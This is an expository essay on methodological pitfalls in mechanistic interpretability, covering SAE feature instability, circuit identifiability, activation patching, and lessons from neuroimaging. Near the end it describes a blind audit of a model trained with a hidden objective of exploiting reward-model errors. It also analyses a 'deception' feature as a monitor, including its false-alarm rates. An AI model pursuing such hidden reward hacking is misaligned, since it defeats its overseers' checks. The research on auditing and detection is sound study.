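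Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features each, had 42% of their features in common. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, the figure was 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Many of these had accurate labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another SAE was active on fragments of words. A researcher who finds no feature for a concept in one SAE therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

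In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 to examine which features are unstable. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. This average is higher than the rate Paulo and Belrose found, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and smaller SAEs, and they compared only decoder directions.

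Removing the unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate for their activating less often. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic labels, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

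But the unstable features were not just noise. Suppose one SAE learns four perpendicular directions, $d_1$ to $d_4$, and another learns

$$\tfrac12(d_1+d_2+d_3+d_4),\quad \tfrac12(d_1+d_2-d_3-d_4),\quad \tfrac12(d_1-d_2+d_3-d_4),\quad \tfrac12(d_1-d_2-d_3+d_4)$$

Every direction in one set has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with every direction in the other, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets span the same four-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that in GPT-2, the unstable features from different SAEs covered much the same part of the activation space.

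They also pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance. But a stable feature, like those found in untrained networks, may reflect only the words in the text.

### Prompts, seeds and models as samples

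More prompts can support a claim about one model. But researchers need SAEs trained from several seeds to learn which features an SAE reliably finds, and several models trained from different seeds to learn what a training procedure produces.

Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that researchers must specify what they expect to be the same in another model. An attention head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so "head 5 in layer 3" may not have the same function in a model trained from another seed. The models might instead be alike in when a kind of head appears during training, how deep in the model it is, or which other heads it works with.

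Trott tested this on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia. In all four sizes, such heads consistently emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and training step alone explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention. The heads' positions varied much more than their timing. The study measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output.

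Nine seeds are still a small sample. If a mechanism appears in all nine, it could still be absent, at 95% confidence, from up to 28% of models trained in the same way. Larger samples are rare because each new seed requires training the whole model again.

### Two pathways that explain the same output

Some disagreements would persist with unlimited data. An explanation is non-identifiable if other, incompatible explanations fit all the evidence of a given kind equally well. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal components $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is

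$$Y = A \text{ or } B$$

so $Y$ is 1 if at least one of them is 1. To test a circuit, the researcher sets every component outside it to 0. If only $A$ remains, the output still equals $X$, and the same is true if only $B$ remains. The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ are therefore all perfectly faithful, however many inputs the researcher tries. Ablating one component at a time is misleading too. Removing $A$ changes nothing because $B$ takes over, and vice versa, so neither seems to matter.

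A preference for simple explanations does not help. It rules out $\{A, B\}$, the only circuit that includes both working pathways, and gives no basis for choosing between the other two because they are symmetric.

Further interventions do help. The table shows the output when the researcher forces one component to 1 while the input is 0. Forcing a component outside the circuit does not change the circuit's output, because the test has already removed that component.

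| | $X=0$ | $X=1$ | $X=0$, $A$ forced to 1 | $X=0$, $B$ forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\{A\}$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\{B\}$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $\{A, B\}$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only $\{A, B\}$ matches the full model in every column. Forcing $A$ to 1 is an interchange intervention because it gives $A$ the value it would have had with the other input. In a real network, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. Until they find those interventions, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the whole set of explanations that fit.

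Stability across datasets cannot show whether an explanation is unique. A method that broke the tie between $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ at random would have an average Jaccard index of 0.5 between runs, no matter how many prompts it used, while one that always took the first candidate would return $\{A\}$ every time and score 1. Unstable circuits may also just reflect noisy estimates. The variance study could not determine how much of the instability it found came from ties and how much from noise. Repeating the search with many more prompts would help, because sampling noise should shrink while ties remain.

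### Preregistration, many pipelines and shared data

To preregister a study, researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the results. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. Both practices stop researchers from trying several analyses and reporting the most favourable one, but different teams can still choose different analyses. The 70 teams tested hypotheses fixed in advance, and they would still have disagreed if each had preregistered its pipeline.

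Some interpretability researchers have adopted preregistration. Li and colleagues fixed their five hypotheses about attention heads in advance. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which examines shortcuts in the data used to score automatic labels, preregistered its follow-up tests and the rules for interpreting them, then added the outcomes without changing the rules. It also lists the unplanned analyses, including the discovery that training and test data overlapped in a software package called delphi. Preregistration still allowed exploration, and it let readers see which results came from it. The number of interpretability researchers who preregister their work is unknown.

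In the 70-team study, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues merged the teams' maps in a meta-analysis that accounted for the teams having analyzed the same data. The merged maps supported four hypotheses, but a majority of teams had supported only one of these. A vote among the teams would have missed the evidence in their maps for the other three. Merging the maps was possible because the teams had shared versions from before thresholding.

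A combined result can still be wrong if the pipelines share an error. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, which applies such methods to maps from 55 of the teams, assumes that every pipeline is correct. But at least four of the 70 teams had used a model that did not fit the question. Similarly, a circuit edge that appears under all seven configurations tried on Llama would be better supported than one that appears under a single configuration, but all seven belong to the same family of gradient-based methods and could share its errors.

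Shared data can also include a test set that no team has seen. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues describe a competition to detect autism from brain scans, in which the organisers held back part of the data. Researchers' cross-validated scores improved the longer they worked with the available data, but the models with the best scores did worse on the held-back scans.

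## Interventions and tests with known answers

Comparing pipelines cannot reveal an error that they all share, but researchers have two stronger checks. They can change the system and see whether it behaves as their explanation predicts, or they can try a method on a system whose workings they already know. Both are much easier with language models than with brains, which is the best reason to expect model analysis to avoid some of the problems of brain imaging.

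### Simulated brain networks

The connections in a living human brain cannot be fully verified, so Stephen Smith and colleagues at Oxford (2011) tested methods on simulated data. For FMRIB's *NetSim*, they generated realistic fMRI signals from networks they had designed and compared how well different methods recovered the connections. Methods based on correlation were often quite successful. Methods based on higher-order statistics were less sensitive, and those that relied on time lags did very poorly. Even with the better methods, it was harder to determine a connection's direction than to detect the connection.

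One of the most sensitive methods on good data was partial correlation, which measures how two signals correlate once a third has been held constant:

$$r_{AC\cdot B} = \frac{r_{AC} - r_{AB}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}}$$

Suppose region A drives B, B drives C, and each of these pairs correlates at 0.6. A and C then correlate at $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ without a direct connection, but their partial correlation controlling for B is zero.

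Lag-based methods assume that if region A drives region B, A's signal changes first. But the blood's response can be slower in one region than another. If A's blood response peaks a second later than B's, A will seem to follow B even though A's neurons fired first.

A method that does well on simulated signals may still fail on real ones. *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series* used the same simulator to compare newer methods for finding the direction of connections, including in networks with feedback loops. The paper acknowledges that any simulator's realism is open to question, and it also applies its two new methods to real scans.

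### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip completely, and an accurate simulation lets researchers record or disable any of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

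"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated chip and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 were necessary for some games but not others. These transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that are not specific to any game. The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game needed to start, but a researcher who concluded from it that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors" would be wrong.

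Other methods also found structure without explaining how the chip works. An algorithm that grouped transistors by their wiring identified some that store digital state, but it sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. Jonas and Kording also studied the activity of single transistors, correlations between them, and connections estimated from their activity. Many of these measures looked surprisingly similar to those from brains, but they did not reveal how the processor organises its computation.

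Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if the experiment had isolated one function, for instance by having the processor repeat a single arithmetic operation. Language model researchers can come closer to isolating a function by writing prompts that differ in only one respect. But they also have to deal with more redundancy. Disabling one transistor stopped every game in 44% of cases, whereas a language model's behavior often barely changes when a component is disabled.

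### Ablation, patching and interchange interventions

A researcher who ablates an activation has to choose what to replace it with. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the GPT-2 Small circuit for completing sentences about Mary and John. Setting heads to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output. They therefore replaced each activation with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. An average over the original sentences would still have carried the information that one name is repeated, because this is true of all of them.

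Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a specific second prompt. To find out which components recall where a landmark is, a researcher would:

1. run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store one component's activation
2. run it on "The Colosseum is in", but insert the stored activation
3. check whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris"

The researcher can also patch a single direction within a component. If $a$ is the activation on the first prompt, $b$ the activation on the second, and $v$ a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

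$$b' = b + (v^\top a - v^\top b)\,v$$

This gives $b$ the same value as $a$ along $v$ and leaves every perpendicular direction alone.

An interchange intervention is a patch that tests a proposed algorithm. Suppose the algorithm for the Mary and John task first determines whether the repeated name came first or second, and then outputs the name in the other position. In "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the repeated name came second, so the algorithm outputs the first name, "Mary". If the researcher replaces this intermediate value with the one from the same sentence beginning "When John and Mary", where the repeated name came first, the algorithm outputs the second name in the original sentence, "John". The researcher then patches the activation that supposedly holds this value in the model and checks whether the model also outputs "John". Interchange intervention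 accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the model and the algorithm give the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory behind these interventions, partly to keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

### Heads that take over when others are removed

Wang and colleagues measured the model's preference with the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting the scores to probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name. Three "name mover" heads appeared to copy the correct name to the output, yet removing all three lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

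When Wang and colleagues repeated their search with the three heads ablated, they found other heads that took over their function, and they added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. A researcher who had tried only the ablation would have concluded that the original three hardly mattered. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to compensate because its training included dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, but they did not test this.

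The completeness test removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The results stayed close when the heads were chosen at random or made up whole classes. But a search for the most damaging sets found some that produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore reproduces most of the model's normal behaviour but does not reliably predict what happens when heads are removed.

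Knowing the circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict a weakness on new prompts. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model rated the wrong name as more likely in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

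### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Ablation can miss a component that matters, and patching can make an irrelevant one look important. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that copies its input $x$. It has three hidden units with the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

Only the third unit carries the signal, because the first varies with the input but cannot affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

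If we now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units, $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, the hidden values change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$ and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching the third unit would have produced the same output, but this patch left that unit unchanged. The variation in the first unit activated the second, which the network otherwise never uses.

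Real MLPs have room for many such directions. The middle vector of an MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 entries, and the next matrix compresses it to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the direction that encodes the position of the repeated name, using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching it has the intended effect. They applied it to the residual stream, which carries the signal, and to an MLP that contributes almost nothing to the task. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction of more than 100% means the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

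| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part the name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

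The direction in the MLP lost most of its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed a part of it that should not have mattered. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Overfitting to particular sentences cannot explain the difference, because the researchers tested both directions on new names, objects and sentence templates.

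They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect. This is a more useful control than a random direction, which is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so almost any direction optimised by a search will have a stronger effect. A fair control repeats the whole search on a component that cannot contain what the search is looking for.

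### The reply to the illusion argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. In their view, the test of removing the ineffective part can also reject genuine directions. When they apply it to the third unit of the copying network, which does carry the signal, the patched output falls from 5 to 1.8.

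This calculation keeps the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch with directions of length 1. Rescaling the remainder to that length brings the output back to 5, but it does the same for the misleading direction, because the network has a single output and both remainders lie on the same line. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this small network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

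Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half while the probability of the correct name barely moves, from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the model in that example has almost no preference to begin with. In these experiments, GPT-2 starts with odds of about 33 to 1, and reducing the logit difference by 46.7% would lower the odds to roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial change even if the answer rarely switches.

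Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got similar results, with an interchange accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Despite their disagreement, neither team thinks this MLP supplies the name's position in normal use, though a researcher who had reported only the 46.7% would have claimed that it does.

### Maps flexible enough to fit a random network

Distributed alignment search normally looks for a direction or linear subspace in a model's activations. If the model stores information in a more complicated form, researchers might want a more flexible map between the activations and the algorithm's variables. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily flexible, almost any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to almost any network that solves it.

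The proof assumes, among other things, that every input produces a different activation vector, which is almost certainly true of a transformer with random weights. The vector then identifies the input, so a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's intermediate value from it. After the swap, the map only has to return some activation that makes the network produce the desired answer, so the map can perform all the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

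The experiments included networks that could not do the task, which the proof did not cover. On sentences like those about Mary and John, Pythia models with random weights reached an interchange accuracy of 100%. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer nonlinear map gave it near-perfect scores throughout training. The scores of linear maps followed the model's actual performance more closely.

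This seems to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify that preference. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself on the task, so they too may have learned part of it. Testing on new names was more informative, because the flexible maps did well on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the training and test sentences shared no names. High interchange accuracy is therefore convincing only if it holds up in such a test and clearly exceeds the score of the same kind of map on a random network.

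### Circuits that pass and fail

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts. The tests allowed a deviation of ten percentage points.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the rest of the model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
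- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. For comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing connections from those.

"Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs" applied its tests to four published circuits and two that were known in advance. The known circuits come from Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer's weights. One program reverses a sequence and the other calculates the proportion of tokens that are "x".

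| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Argument names in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Naming a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 Small, while the others come from much smaller transformers. Both were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole model, so they are not arbitrary. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the Mary and John circuit, and about half from the circuit for years, with little loss. Wang and colleagues had found that every head in their circuit made some difference. The two results are compatible because a necessary head can have unnecessary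 connections.

A circuit passes any of the three tests whenever the test fails to detect a problem, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a problem. They also found that the damage from removing a circuit is an unreliable measure by itself. When they removed components by replacing their activations with those from altered prompts, removing the whole model did less damage than removing only the Mary and John circuit.

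### Planted answers and blind audits

The correct answer is known for compiled programs, but they are much tidier than anything a model learns from text. Published circuits are more realistic, but researchers cannot be sure that they are complete, and newer models may have been trained on descriptions of them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the Mary and John circuit, lists particular heads and refers to published accounts. The answer credits the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and Berkeley. An AI agent that names the right heads may therefore be repeating its training data rather than reporting what it found by analysing the model.

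A blind audit avoids this problem because only the organisers know the answer. In one that Anthropic published in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The fourth had no access to the model's internals or training data. The successful teams had both, and they used SAEs, searched the data and questioned the model, so it is unclear how much the analysis of activations contributed to their success. Four teams and one model are also too few to estimate a general success rate.

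### From an active region to a mental process

Even a well-tested link between a feature and a behaviour does not establish what the feature's activity means on a new prompt. Imaging researchers know this problem as reverse inference, which Russell Poldrack criticised in an influential 2006 paper. Forward inference estimates how likely a region is to be active when a mental process is occurring, while reverse inference estimates how likely the process is when the region is active. These two probabilities can differ greatly. *Segregation of the human medial prefrontal cortex in social cognition* estimated both from a database of experiments.

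*When fixing problems kills personal development* describes the classic mistake of treating activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of conflict between competing thoughts or responses. Many papers did this because early studies had found that the region responds to such conflict, but it also responds to physical or mental effort without any conflict. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* makes a similar objection to studies of moral judgment that treated activity in certain regions as evidence of emotion or deliberate reasoning, although those regions take part in many processes.

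Reverse inference can be valid, but its strength depends on how selective the region is and how common the process is. Activity in a region that is active in many tasks is weak evidence for any one of them, so *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* combines many studies to learn which processes a pattern of activity predicts.

The same reasoning applies to an SAE feature labelled "deception". Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are deceptive, and that the feature is active on 90% of deceptive answers and 5% of honest ones. Among 10,000 answers, it will correctly flag 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. The share of alarms that are right is

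$$P(\text{deceptive}\mid\text{active}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.15$$

In a test set where half the answers are deceptive, about 95% of the same feature's alarms would be correct. The feature would have to flag only about 0.9% of honest answers for half of its alarms to be correct when 1% of answers are deceptive.

A second detector with the same error rates would raise the figure to about 77% when both flag an answer, but only if their false alarms were independent. It would add much less if both detectors reacted to sarcasm or role-play. Steering can show that strengthening the feature makes a model lie, but not how often the feature is active when the model is telling the truth.
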